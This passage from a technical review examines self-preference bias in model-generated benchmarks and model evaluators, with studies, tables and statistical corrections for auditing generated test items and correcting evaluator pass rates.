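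Human grades make a better standard where researchers can afford them. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which covers seven languages, measures how much more an evaluator prefers a related model's answers than people do, which adjusts for the answers' real quality. It then subtracts the same excess for six control evaluators, to adjust for features that models in general overrate. Most of the pairs it tested still showed self-preference. Without human grades, disagreements between evaluators can be impossible to interpret. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific agents, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the related model GPT-5.6 Luna second out of nine, while the other two evaluators ranked it fourth. The developers could not tell whether Sol's ranking came from self-preference or from something the other evaluators missed.

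### Repetitive texts and the direction of translation

Xu and colleagues think the bias comes partly from models writing badly in languages they were trained on very little. A model with limited Bemba repeats the same content and phrasing, and it then translates this narrow range of text better than other models do.

The study compared texts by their overlap in short sequences of characters, averaging the five closest matches for each text. GPT's Bemba texts scored 37.8 against other GPT texts and about 32 against Gemini's and Claude's. Some texts broke down into repetition. In 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT's, a sequence of four words recurred at least ten times. In one Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini repeated a single word dozens of times, then translated the passage into a normal English sentence. When the models translated Gemini's broken Bemba texts, the repetition remained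 in 81% of Gemini's translations, 87% of GPT's and 95% of Claude's.

This account can't be complete, because Claude wrote no broken texts and had the largest bias when it did both jobs. The generator may also have chosen sentences it knew how to translate, since the original instructions asked for a text and its translation together. But asking for the text alone barely changed the average bias for Bemba and Aymara, which was 0.44 ranks without the translation and 0.42 with it.

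The bias mostly disappeared when the models translated out of English. When each model both generated the test set and evaluated the translations, the bias ranged from −0.145 to +0.138 across the two languages. Xu and colleagues point out that each model's English texts are more varied and more similar to the other models' English texts, so no model has much of a distinctive style that could bias the results.

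However, the bias from grading alone disappeared too, going from an average of −0.35 into English to +0.01 out of English. People wrote those texts, so repetitive writing by the generator can't be the reason. Both results may arise because a model misreads a Bemba sentence the same way when translating it and when grading the translation, and so doesn't detect its own mistake. It may also favor its own English because the wording is familiar. When the translation is in Bemba, the evaluator may know the language too poorly to prefer one version over another. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

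Bias of any kind is small for easier languages. In Chinese-to-English translation, each model gave itself the highest average score on its own test, but never by more than a tenth of a point on the six-point scale.

If repetition causes some of the bias, removing repetitive texts should reduce it. For each generator, Xu and colleagues compared the 50 texts most similar to its other texts, the 50 least similar, and 50 chosen at random. The table shows the bias when the generator also grades, averaged over Bemba and Aymara.

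| Texts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| Random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| Least similar | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

Choosing varied texts instead of random ones reduced Gemini's bias by about a quarter and Claude's by 3%, but slightly increased GPT's. Gemini wrote most of the broken texts, so the filter may have helped mainly by removing those. The filter needs so few resources that it is worth using, but most of the bias remains.

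Xu and colleagues also applied their method to open-ended questions in the style of Chatbot Arena, in English and Bemba. The generator wrote each question to fit a topic, a difficulty and an imagined writer, and the evaluator graded the replies for accuracy, coverage and clarity. This tests whether self-bias is specific to translation, but the effect of the generated questions is harder to isolate because open-ended replies have no established automatic metric that can be used as MetricX is for translation.

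### Other ways to vary the roles

Several studies vary one role and hold the rest fixed. *RankJudge* (2026) tests how well 21 models judge conversations. Its developers rebuilt the test with Claude Opus 4.7 as the generator instead of GPT-5.5, keeping the source documents, instructions and filters the same. GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh, and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other models barely moved, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times. These shifts are evidence of generator self-bias in models much newer than the ones Xu and colleagues tested.

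Changing the generator can also shift all evaluators' scores in the same direction. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), another test of evaluators, GPT-4o generates a flawed answer for each question. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote 200 of these answers, scores changed by 17.8 points on average, and every evaluator did worse. The evaluators' ranking stayed much the same, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 1.00. GPT-4o's ratings of how subtle the flaws were did not predict the difference in scores, because it had rated the two sets almost equally.

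Rahmani and colleagues studied search engines from a competition, using queries written by people or models and relevance judgments made by people or GPT-4. In their regression, the interaction between GPT-4 queries and GPT-4 judgments is positive on one measure of search quality (+0.026) and negative on another (−0.040). This interaction describes the scores of all the search engines rather than the advantage of those built on GPT, so it does not show whether favouritism compounds. Measuring that advantage would require a three-way term for GPT queries, GPT judgments and GPT-based engines, which the regression lacks. The 5,740 scores also come from only 82 queries, of which GPT-4 wrote 18, so p-values just under 0.05 are weak evidence. *SynDL* (2024), which used search engines from the same competition, had found that GPT-based ones did not rank higher under GPT-4's judgments.

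*Zero-shot Benchmarking* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025), whose prompts Xu and colleagues adapted, has the most complete comparison of generator and evaluator combinations. It pairs seven generators with seven evaluators and compares each pair's ranking of 22 models with Chatbot Arena's. Subtracting the average for each generator and each evaluator from the published results shows that using one model in both roles raises agreement with the Arena by only about 0.6 percentage points.

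Rank agreement is a poor way to detect self-bias. A ranking of 22 models contains 231 pairs, and any one model appears in only 21 of them. If a benchmark wrongly moves the model that wrote it from third place to first, two pairs reverse and agreement falls by 0.9 percentage points, so a generated benchmark can match the human ranking closely and still put the wrong model first.

### Hard cases

Some faults are hard to trace to either the items or the evaluator. A practical test is to replace the evaluator and keep the same items. If the fault remains, it comes from the items.

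By this test, a wrong answer key is an item error, even though it takes effect during grading, because any evaluator that follows the key will repeat the mistake. If there is no key and the evaluator is wrong about the answer, a different evaluator may well get it right, so the error belongs to the evaluator. An evaluator may also overrule the key, which corrects an item error if the key is wrong but creates an evaluator error if the key is right.

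A rubric written by the generator is also part of the item, whereas any fault in a rubric that the evaluator writes just before grading belongs to the evaluator. Rubrics may reward whatever their author would have included in an answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that different models write substantially different rubrics, and that replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved accuracy by an average of 27% on 1,147 difficult comparisons.

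A good rubric may not prevent self-preference in the separate step of applying it. Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even with rubric criteria that a program could check. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found hardly any. In that study, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each graded both models' answers. Under either evaluator, the two sets of answers had average scores within 0.012 of each other, and all the averages were between 0.86 and 0.89. With one model per company, though, a real difference in quality could hide a small preference.

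A model that filters the items before the test has a separate role from the generator and the evaluator. Its choices remain when the evaluator is replaced, so its bias belongs to the items, but that bias often puts the filtering model itself at a disadvantage. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, explains why for benchmarks that keep only the items most models fail. Suppose four models attempt each item, and an item stays if fewer than two of them solve it. Model A's result affects the decision only when exactly one of the other three solved the item. The item then stays if A fails and is removed if A succeeds, so A's part in the filtering can never raise its own score, as long as the same answers are used for filtering and scoring.

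Li simulated such panels using stored results from BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. A member's own vote lowered its score by 4.1 points on a panel of eight models and by 0.4 points on a panel of 96. When filtering and scoring used answers to different versions of the prompts, members of eight-model panels still lost 1.2 points. Models that hadn't voted lost about 0.7 points when their relatives held four of the eight seats rather than one. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) had already found that filtering with one model makes others built on the same base fall several places in the ranking.

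The effect may also exist in MMLU-Pro, a widely used benchmark whose developers removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. On the original questions that remained, five of those models scored an average of 1.7 points lower than their overall accuracy would predict. Llama-2-13B scored 5.4 points lower than predicted, while Yi-6B scored about one point higher. A later review removed more questions, and Li can't separate the effect of that review from the effect of the filter.

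A filter that removes items with disputed keys has the opposite effect, because it keeps the items on which the filtering model agrees with the key. If the generator filters its own items in both ways, the two effects can offset each other in its score without making any item fairer. A fully crossed design would therefore vary the filter as well as the generator and the evaluator.

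## Validity of a generated benchmark and how to audit it

People use benchmark results to judge how well a model performs, which of several models is best, how far apart they are, and whether a model is safe enough to release. A fault in a generated test can invalidate one of these conclusions without affecting another.

### Which conclusions survive

The generated reading questions that Gill and colleagues studied were easier for models than the human-written ones. An easier test can still help someone choose a model, as long as it raises every model's score by about the same amount, but it would understate how often models make mistakes. Easy questions can also shrink the gaps between models, because no score can exceed 100%, and a buyer may then underrate a better, more expensive model.

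Bommarito traced a similar inflation to SHELF's generated documents, which often contain the words of their own labels. The subject's name appears in the first 200 words of 19.1% of them, compared with 6.1% of passages from real books. Deleting each document's label words lowered scores by about 3.4 points, while deleting the same number of random words made almost no difference. Neither deletion changed the models' order much, and the rank correlation between scores before and after removing label words was 0.987.

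A safety decision usually depends on an absolute score, so a correct ranking is not enough. Suppose three models misbehave in 12%, 8% and 4% of real situations, and a developer will release only models below 5%. A generated test that elicits half of the misbehaviour gives rates of 6%, 4% and 2%. The ranking is correct, but the model that misbehaves in 8% of real situations passes. A biased test can also get the ranking wrong without affecting the decision, for example if it swaps the scores of two models that misbehave in 1% and 2% of situations when the limit is 10%.

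### BenchBench

Most studies of generated tests examine one or two generators. BenchBench, by Zheng and colleagues, compares several on the same assignment. It starts from four existing benchmarks in computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe). Some have versions in two languages or with images, making nine versions in all. Six generators each wrote about 300 items for every version, with quotas for topic, difficulty and format. Two more, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, wrote items only for computer science in English.

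Between ten and twelve models then answered the items. The results form a matrix with a row for each test taker and a column for each generator, and each cell holds the test taker's average score on that generator's items. Of the 16,669 items, 14,893 survived the automatic checks. Zheng and colleagues derive three main measures from this material:

broken-item rate = 1 − (items kept / items written)

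item discrimination = correlation between answering the item correctly and scoring well on the other items

family advantage = average score on items by the test taker's own family − average score on items by other families

An item counts as broken if it violates the format rules or if a checking model flags it as ambiguous, badly posed or having the wrong answer in the key. An item's discrimination is high when strong models get it right and weak ones get it wrong. A negative value means the weaker models did better, which is often a sign of an error in the answer key.

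| Generator | Broken items | Average discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek | 7.8% | 0.213 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 |

Generators that wrote more broken items also tended to write less discriminating items, with a correlation of about −0.62. Zheng and colleagues conclude that many tests look hard because their items are faulty. This is plausible, since the checks surely miss some bad items, and miss more when a generator writes more of them. But the correlation rests on the six generators in the table, and it falls to about −0.15 without GPT-5 mini. Among the eight generators of the English computer science items, it is close to zero.

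Models' skill at answering questions only loosely predicted their skill at writing them, with a rank correlation of about 0.37. The measure of item quality combined discrimination, the broken-item rate and the share of items with negative discrimination. At most eight models did both tasks, so the true relationship could be strong or absent. A developer therefore has no good reason to assume that the strongest model will write the best test.

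### How large are the family effects?

Zheng and colleagues describe family advantages as typically modest in aggregate. They warn that a family that writes harder items will seem biased against itself, because its models face a harder test when they take their own. The right-hand column below roughly corrects for this, using their published averages for English computer science to subtract how much easier or harder the test takers as a whole found each family's items.

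| Family | Advantage on own items (points) | After adjusting for difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.1 |
| Gemini | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Doubao | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| Llama | +1.0 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Grok | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen | −3.1 | +1.1 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −6.1 |

Qwen appeared to do worse on its own items because the items it wrote were hard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did seem to do worse on its own items, though the size of the effect is uncertain with only 243 answers. The other adjusted figures are within about a point of zero.

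The family advantage in BenchBench is modest, whereas the seven generators studied by Yuan and colleagues gained the equivalent of about 7 points on their own mathematics tests. Three features of BenchBench may explain the difference. It discarded items with suspect keys before calculating the advantage, and wrong keys were the largest source of self-bias that Yuan and colleagues found. Many of its comparisons involve a relative of the generator rather than the generator itself. And the average score on its items was about 88%, which leaves little room for any model to gain. The modest effects are therefore good evidence about filtered tests that are easy for most models, but they don't rule out strong self-bias in unfiltered tests or in other kinds of task. In RankJudge, for example, where the task is judging conversations, both generators ranked higher on their own tests.

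### Agreement with human rankings

Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, make wrong answer keys less likely by giving the generator a source document. Software splits the document into its original sections. A model then lists the topics in each section and writes one question per topic, with the section's text included in its prompt. The test takers answer without the document. To compare the generated questions with human work, they generated questions from passages in 12 datasets that already had human-written ones, then had 13 models answer both sets.

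With multiple-choice questions pooled from five generators, the rank correlation between the human and generated versions was 0.91 and the correlation between scores was 0.74. The difference between these figures exaggerates how much better the generated version preserves rankings than scores. The ranking uses each model's average over all the datasets, which smooths out chance variation, while the score correlation treats every dataset separately. The 13 models also ranged from one with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, and models that differ so widely are easy to rank. Even with a rank correlation of 0.91, a model's positions on the two versions differ by about 1.6 places (root mean square).

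The results depended heavily on the generator. GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions so easy that every model scored near 100%. The score correlation fell to 0.28, but the rank correlation was still 0.75, so the questions still partly preserved the order of the models. Majurski and Matuszek suspect that the questions were too long, because details added to remove ambiguity also hint at the answer. Llama 4 Maverick's questions best reproduced the ranking from the human-written questions, with a rank correlation of 0.92. However, Maverick had also reworded the human-written questions to make sense without the passage and written their wrong answer options. Two other models did the same rewording with similar results, so this is probably not a serious problem.

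Open-ended questions did worse, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for the pooled set. A later test used textbooks to imitate six subjects of MMLU-Pro and reached 0.83.

Zero-shot benchmarking, the method of Pombal and colleagues, uses one prompt to write test items and another to grade the answers, with no source documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the items and graded the answers. The resulting English ranking of 22 models agreed with Chatbot Arena on 86% of pairs and disagreed on 33 of the 231. Agreement was 83% for an average of standard benchmarks and 90% for real Arena questions. In French, the generated items did better than translated Arena questions by only one pair out of 66.

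Increasing the test from 100 items to 500 added only 2.5 percentage points of agreement, while varying the topics, styles and imagined writers in the generator's prompt added more than 6. A developer with a limited budget should spend it on variety, since extra items of the same kind have the same gaps.

*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) tested five models in systems that look up documents before answering. The generated and human-written tests often ranked the models differently, and on some measures the order was closer to reversed than preserved. Five models make only ten pairs, so a few pairs with similar scores could account for much of the disagreement. BenchBench found that agreement with a reference ranking varied sharply between subjects, so a high correlation in one subject is weak evidence about another. Even a small human-written test of the right construct is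 a better check.

### Checking the keys

An audit should run quick checks on every item and reserve human review for what remains. It should check the answer keys first, because wrong keys distort scores and favour the generator. Several models that had no part in writing the items should solve them without seeing the key, and a person should review the items where their answers differ from the key.

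*CHIMERA* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a weaker version of this check. Its dataset contains 9,225 problems in mathematics and science, intended for training models rather than testing them. GPT-5 wrote the problems, and both GPT-5 and o4-mini had to approve each one. GPT-5 was therefore checking its own work, and OpenAI makes both models. Both also saw the proposed answer, and a model may be convinced by a wrong answer that it would not have reached alone.

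An invented example shows how much the independence of solvers matters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answer keys are wrong, and an item passes only if two solvers both reproduce its key. Each solver reproduces 20 of the wrong keys. If the second solver's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it repeats four of the first solver's 20, and four wrong keys pass. If it repeats 60% of those 20 mistakes, 12 pass.

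The check also flags items with correct keys. If both solvers correctly answer 75% of the 900 such items, the check flags the other 225 because at least one solver gets each of them wrong. The flagged items would then include more than two with correct keys for every one with a bad key.

None of this works for questions about a model's tendencies, because they have no correct answer. Someone has to read the answer keys for those questions, and limit testing can help catch reversed ones.

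### Answering without the evidence

A question about a video should be unanswerable without the video. *SOMA* dropped 45.9% of its 3,928 generated questions because at least two of four models answered them correctly without the video.

That figure overstates how many questions were answerable without the video. Each question had four options, so at least two of four models guessing independently would be right about 26% of the time. If the models guessed whenever a question gave no clue to its answer, roughly 27% of the questions were answerable without the video, and the rest of those removed were lucky guesses. Repeating the test with the options in a different order would separate the answerable questions from the lucky guesses. *SOMA* then had a person inspect every remaining question and ended up with 1,632, including some counting questions written by hand.

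The same check works for reading tests if the auditor withholds the passage. For multiple-choice items with no supporting material, the auditor can show the model only the answer options. A model that still beats chance has found a pattern in the wrong answers.

### Duplicates and gaps

Software can find near-copies by comparing short sequences of words. In *InfoSynth*, Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated programming problems with GPT-4o and removed any whose text was roughly 75% or more similar to another's. This catches repeated wording but misses the same problem retold with a different story.

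They also measure how much a new set differs from an old one. Each problem becomes a point in an embedding space, and if *q* describes how densely the new problems fill that space and *p* describes the old ones, then

novelty = ∫ *q*(x) log( *q*(x) / *p*(x) ) dx

The value is high when the new set has many problems in regions of embedding space where the old set has few. A low value can alert a developer that a supposedly new test mostly repeats a published one. As with other embedding measures, though, irrelevant problems raise the value as readily as useful ones.

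A written plan makes gaps in a benchmark easier to find. After every batch, BenchBench's software counted the items in each category and prompted the generator for more in any category below its quota. This check can't reveal topics missing from the plan itself, and BenchBench took its topics from existing benchmarks, so it would repeat their omissions.

### What 100 clean items establish

People should then review a random sample of the finished test. If a share *p* of the items is faulty, the chance of finding no faulty items in a sample of 100 is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%. An auditor who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 3% of the items are faulty. In a benchmark of 10,000 items, that still allows almost 300 faulty ones. Lowering the limit to 1% requires a sample of about 300 with no faulty items.

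A 3% error rate can change the ranking of two models if their scores are close. If every error is a wrong answer key, and the model that generated the benchmark gives the keyed wrong answer 50 percentage points more often than a rival does, the generator gains 1.5 points on the rival. That is enough to reverse a one-point gap but matters little if the gap is 10 points.

The 3% limit also assumes that the reviewers notice every fault. In BenchBench's human audit, two people both rated 146 items. At least one of them found a fatal flaw in five items, and they agreed on 97.3% of all items, so they disagreed about four and agreed on a flaw in only one. Either some flaws were debatable or each reviewer missed some. If reviewers catch only half the faults, finding none in 100 items is compatible with an error rate of almost 6%.

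Faults can also cluster by topic. If the generator produced faulty items on one topic, and that topic makes up 2% of the test, a random sample of 100 items has a 13% chance of including none from that topic. Sampling a few items from every topic guards against this.

Audited samples usually contain some errors. Garg and colleagues checked 100 problems from each of six generated sets and found 96 to 98 correct in each. A result of 97 correct out of 100 is compatible with an error rate between 0.6% and 8.5% in the full set. Majurski and Matuszek found 111 correct out of 120 in their imitation of MMLU-Pro.

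Reviewing a sample of items one by one cannot reveal a fault in the test as a whole. Gill and colleagues' generated questions each passed review but were still too easy. A reviewer reading single items also could not tell that they favor the model that generated them.

### Items that favour the generator

Detecting that advantage requires the answers of many models. An item shows *differential item functioning* when it behaves differently for different groups of test takers who have the same ability, as *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) explains. A common way to test for it is to fit this equation to each item:

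log odds of a correct answer = *a* + *b* × ability + *c* × (1 if the model belongs to the generator's family, 0 if not)

Here *a* measures how easy the item is and *b* how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The quantity of interest is *c*, the advantage a model gets from belonging to the generator's family. If *c* is 1.1 and a model from another family has a 50% chance of answering correctly, an equally able model from the generator's family has a 75% chance.

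The hard part is measuring ability fairly. Auditors often use the total score on the same test, but this can hide the bias they are looking for. Suppose the generator and a rival are equally able, but the generator scores 75% on its own test and the rival scores 70%, with the advantage spread evenly over the items. Matching on total score pairs the generator with abler models that also score 75%, so no item looks unusual and *c* is close to zero for every item. The method can detect items that favour the generator more than the rest of the test does, but not an advantage spread evenly across the test. To detect that, auditors have to estimate ability from items the generator did not write, such as a reference benchmark or the other columns of a matrix like BenchBench's.

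*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) does not apply the classical test to translated benchmarks, because language itself changes how well models perform, so "equal ability" across languages has no clear meaning.

The other obstacle is that there are few models and many items. With five models from the generator's family and 35 others, the difference in accuracy between the groups on a single item has a standard error of up to 24 percentage points, so only a very large advantage would be detectable. And among 1,000 fair items, a test at the 5% level will flag about 50 by chance. An auditor can do better by pooling items of one type, such as all those on one topic.

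*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) uses replication to filter out false positives. It divides the models into two halves by owner, estimates in each half which items favour which families, and checks whether the same items stand out in both. If the estimates were pure noise, only 20% of the items in the most extreme fifth for one half would also be in the most extreme fifth for the other. To find out what the items that stand out in both halves have in common, it pairs them with ordinary items of the same kind and has two models label the content of each item without being told which group it belongs to.

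Such checks were still rare in 2025, when the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* called their systematic use across model families "nascent". They also can't settle whether a flagged item is unfair, so someone has to read it and decide. A family may do unusually well on geometry items because it is good at geometry, which is part of what a mathematics test should measure.

### Repairs that add bias

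Discarding suspect items can distort a test. In the invented example with two solvers, discarding every flagged item cuts the share of wrong keys from 10% to under 2%, but it also removes 225 sound items that were hard for at least one solver. By construction, both solvers would score 100% on the remaining items if they gave the same answers again. Models that help clean a test should therefore not be ranked on it.

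Garg and colleagues' pipeline has a version of this flaw, because it favours what GPT-4o can already do. It keeps a problem only if GPT-4o can write a solution that passes GPT-4o's own tests. The published scores imply that 163 of 997 problems derived from a LeetCode collection passed this filter. Those 163 were less novel than the full set, which Garg and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o having more trouble with unfamiliar problems.

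Changing an answer key can shift the advantage from one model to another. If another model supplies the new answers, that model and its relatives benefit wherever those answers are wrong. A majority vote of several models spreads the benefit among those that make the most common mistakes, and it penalises a model that is right when the others are wrong. An answer should be changed only when there is evidence for the new one, such as a calculation, a source or an expert's explanation. If two answers are defensible, the question should be rewritten or removed.

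Rewording is the hardest repair to judge. Garg and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite its problem descriptions to cover unusual inputs, because many tests enforced rules that the descriptions left out. The table shows the percentage of problems that each of four models solved before and after the rewrite, in sets derived from MBPP (a collection of short Python problems) and from LeetCode.

| Model | MBPP-based, before | After | LeetCode-based, before | After |
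|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 58.3 | 70.1 | 40.6 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 57.0 | 67.4 | 45.3 | 48.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.3 | 64.8 | 44.7 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.0 | 63.6 | 44.7 | 49.1 |

On the MBPP-based problems, every model gained between 9 and 12 points and their ranking stayed the same. On the LeetCode-based ones, o4-mini rose from last place to a tie for second, and Claude fell to last. Chance may explain some of these changes, since each version had fewer than 200 problems. Much of the gain is legitimate, because a model can't follow a rule that isn't stated. But the scores don't show whether the rewrite made the descriptions fairer or phrased them in a way that happens to suit OpenAI's models. Having a person or another company's model do the same rewrite would help separate these explanations.

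### When the auditor is a model

Models can do most of this auditing, and a developer with thousands of items will want them to, but CHIMERA shows the risk of relying on them. Zhu and colleagues tested whether its problems were as good as those in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by human experts. They assembled sets of three problems in mathematics or physics, one from the exam, one by GPT-5 and one by Gemini 3 Pro. Two evaluators, who didn't know the sources, ranked the problems in each set for clarity, soundness and depth of reasoning, giving the best 3 points and the worst 1.

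| Evaluator | Human experts | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.14 | 2.67 | 2.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.30 | 2.53 | 2.18 |

The experts' problems averaged 1.14 in o4-mini's rankings, so o4-mini must have ranked them last at least 86% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro must have ranked them last at least 70% of the time. Zhu and colleagues conclude, fairly cautiously, that the evaluators judged the generated problems comparable to human ones.

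Zhu and colleagues kept the evaluators separate from the generators to avoid self-preference, though each evaluator comes from the same company as one of the generators. Favoring models from the same company can't explain much of the result, because both evaluators ranked GPT-5's problems first and the experts' last. A preference that models share would explain it better. Zhu and colleagues told the generators to define every variable and state every assumption, and CHIMERA's problems average 211 words. Experts writing for other experts may leave more unsaid. An evaluator that rewards explicit, familiar prose would rank the experts' problems last even if they were just as sound.

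The experts' problems might also be worse. Some may be ambiguous or have wrong keys, and a ranking doesn't show how large a difference the evaluators saw. But Zhu and colleagues' other results give some reason to doubt the judgement about depth. A small Qwen model solved 37.5% of CHIMERA's problems and only 7.3% of the text-only questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Zhu and colleagues also found that training on CHIMERA improved models more than training on an equal number of problems from another collection. This is evidence that the problems are useful for training, but not that they would make a better test.

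Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges can share the generators' biases, and that they did no large-scale human evaluation. A smaller one, with experts grading a few dozen of the same sets of three, could have resolved much of the uncertainty. Alternatively, the researchers could have a model rewrite the exam's problems in its own style, then check that the mathematics is unchanged and ask the evaluators again. If the rewritten problems moved from last place to first, that would show that the evaluators had been grading the prose.

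## Checking and correcting a model used as evaluator

Zhu and colleagues could not tell whether their evaluators were grading the mathematics or the prose, because no experts had graded the same problems. The first step in checking an evaluator is to have people grade a sample of the test takers' answers. The evaluator then grades the same answers without seeing the human grades, and the developer compares the two sets. The simplest comparison is *raw agreement*, the percentage of answers that the people and the evaluator grade the same way.

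### Why raw agreement misleads

Raw agreement can be high even when the evaluator misses most mistakes. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs from school assignments. The same models then judged whether each piece was valid, and experts labelled the feedback from six of them. Most evaluators accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but identified less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

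Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so failing to catch it hardly affected raw agreement. An evaluator that passes 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback agrees with the experts 91% of the time, while one that passes everything agrees 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but passed only 83.8% of the valid feedback, which works out to a raw agreement of about 82%. A developer choosing among these three by raw agreement would therefore pick the evaluator that passes everything.

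Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, recommend reporting Cohen's kappa as well:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the evaluator would match the labels if it passed the same proportion of answers at random. An evaluator that passes everything has a kappa of zero. But kappa also depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers. Suppose an evaluator passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Its kappa is 0.70 if half the answers are correct and 0.39 if 95% are. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) therefore argues for averaging the share of correct answers that the evaluator passes and the share of wrong ones that it fails. That average is 85% for either mix.

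Norman and colleagues tested 21 evaluators on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between pairs of answers, and found that 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement of about a third, but correcting 85% for that much chance agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Their agreement figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, while their kappa apparently includes them, which probably explains most of the difference.

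Checking an evaluator's consistency does not replace checking its agreement with people. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent evaluator in the study, with a reliability of 0.992 when it judged the same pairs again. But it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though each answer appeared equally often in both positions.

Even very high agreement doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between models. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) measured how often statistical tests on evaluators' scores found a difference where there was none. For ratings on a scale, this error was most common when agreement was nominally "almost perfect", and its rate became normal only when agreement exceeded 0.99. A small bias towards one model barely lowers agreement, and if the evaluator is otherwise precise, there is little noise to mask the bias, so a test can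 mistake it for a real difference.

### The correction formula

Two numbers describe an evaluator that passes or fails each answer. Its *true pass rate* is the share of correct answers that it passes, and its *false pass rate* is the share of wrong answers that it passes. The answers it passes are a mixture of the two kinds:

observed pass rate = true rate × true pass rate + (1 − true rate) × false pass rate

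Here the true rate is the share of the test taker's answers that are correct. Solving for it gives

true rate = (observed pass rate − false pass rate) / (true pass rate − false pass rate)

If an evaluator passes 90% of correct answers, 20% of wrong ones and 62% of a test taker's answers, the share that is actually correct is (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.60. Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as evaluators.

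Without the correction, this evaluator overstates the score of any test taker that is right less than two-thirds of the time and understates the score of any that is right more often. It also shrinks the gap between two test takers to 70% of its real size. If its pass rates for right and wrong answers are each the same for every test taker, the ranking doesn't change.

### Each test taker needs its own rates

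Suppose the evaluator also answers the test questions. It too gets 60% right, but it marks 35% of its own wrong answers as correct.

| Test taker | Observed pass rate | Corrected with the usual rates | Corrected with its own rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The evaluator itself | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Correcting the scores with the usual rates turns a false lead of 6 points into one of almost 9, because the formula divides the whole difference, including the error, by 0.70. The weaker the evaluator, the more the formula magnifies any difference in error rates that the developer has ignored. The developer therefore has to estimate the rates separately for each model tested, using labels on that model's answers.

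Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, where Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Using Mistral Large as the evaluator gave the following results:

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
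| Correction with separate rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse. The separate correction avoided a confident mistake, but its interval is too wide to be useful. Mistral Large barely distinguished Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones, with a true pass rate only 0.09 above the false pass rate, compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

Such differences can arise without self-preference. Gemma 4 31B also put its relative Gemma 3 behind, by 11.5 points before correction. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference between the two pass rates for each test taker, and making weaker claims if that difference is small or varies between test takers. The corrected result can still be wrong when this check is passed. In mathematics, the difference did not vary significantly between the two models, yet the shared correction with Mistral Large gave Qwen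 a statistically significant lead of 8.9 points when the models were practically tied.

### How far a few hundred labels go

The pass rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of labels, and an honest interval has to include that uncertainty. Lee and colleagues use

standard error = √( *o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₁ ) / (*t* − *f*)

Here *o* is the observed pass rate on *n* answers, *θ* is the corrected rate, and *t* and *f* are the true and false pass rates. People have labelled *m*₁ answers as correct and *m*₀ as wrong. The first term under the root shrinks as the evaluator grades more answers, but only more human labels reduce the other two. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the full interval, which includes small-sample adjustments, contained the true value about 95% of the time. The uncorrected interval almost never did, except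 at a few levels of accuracy.

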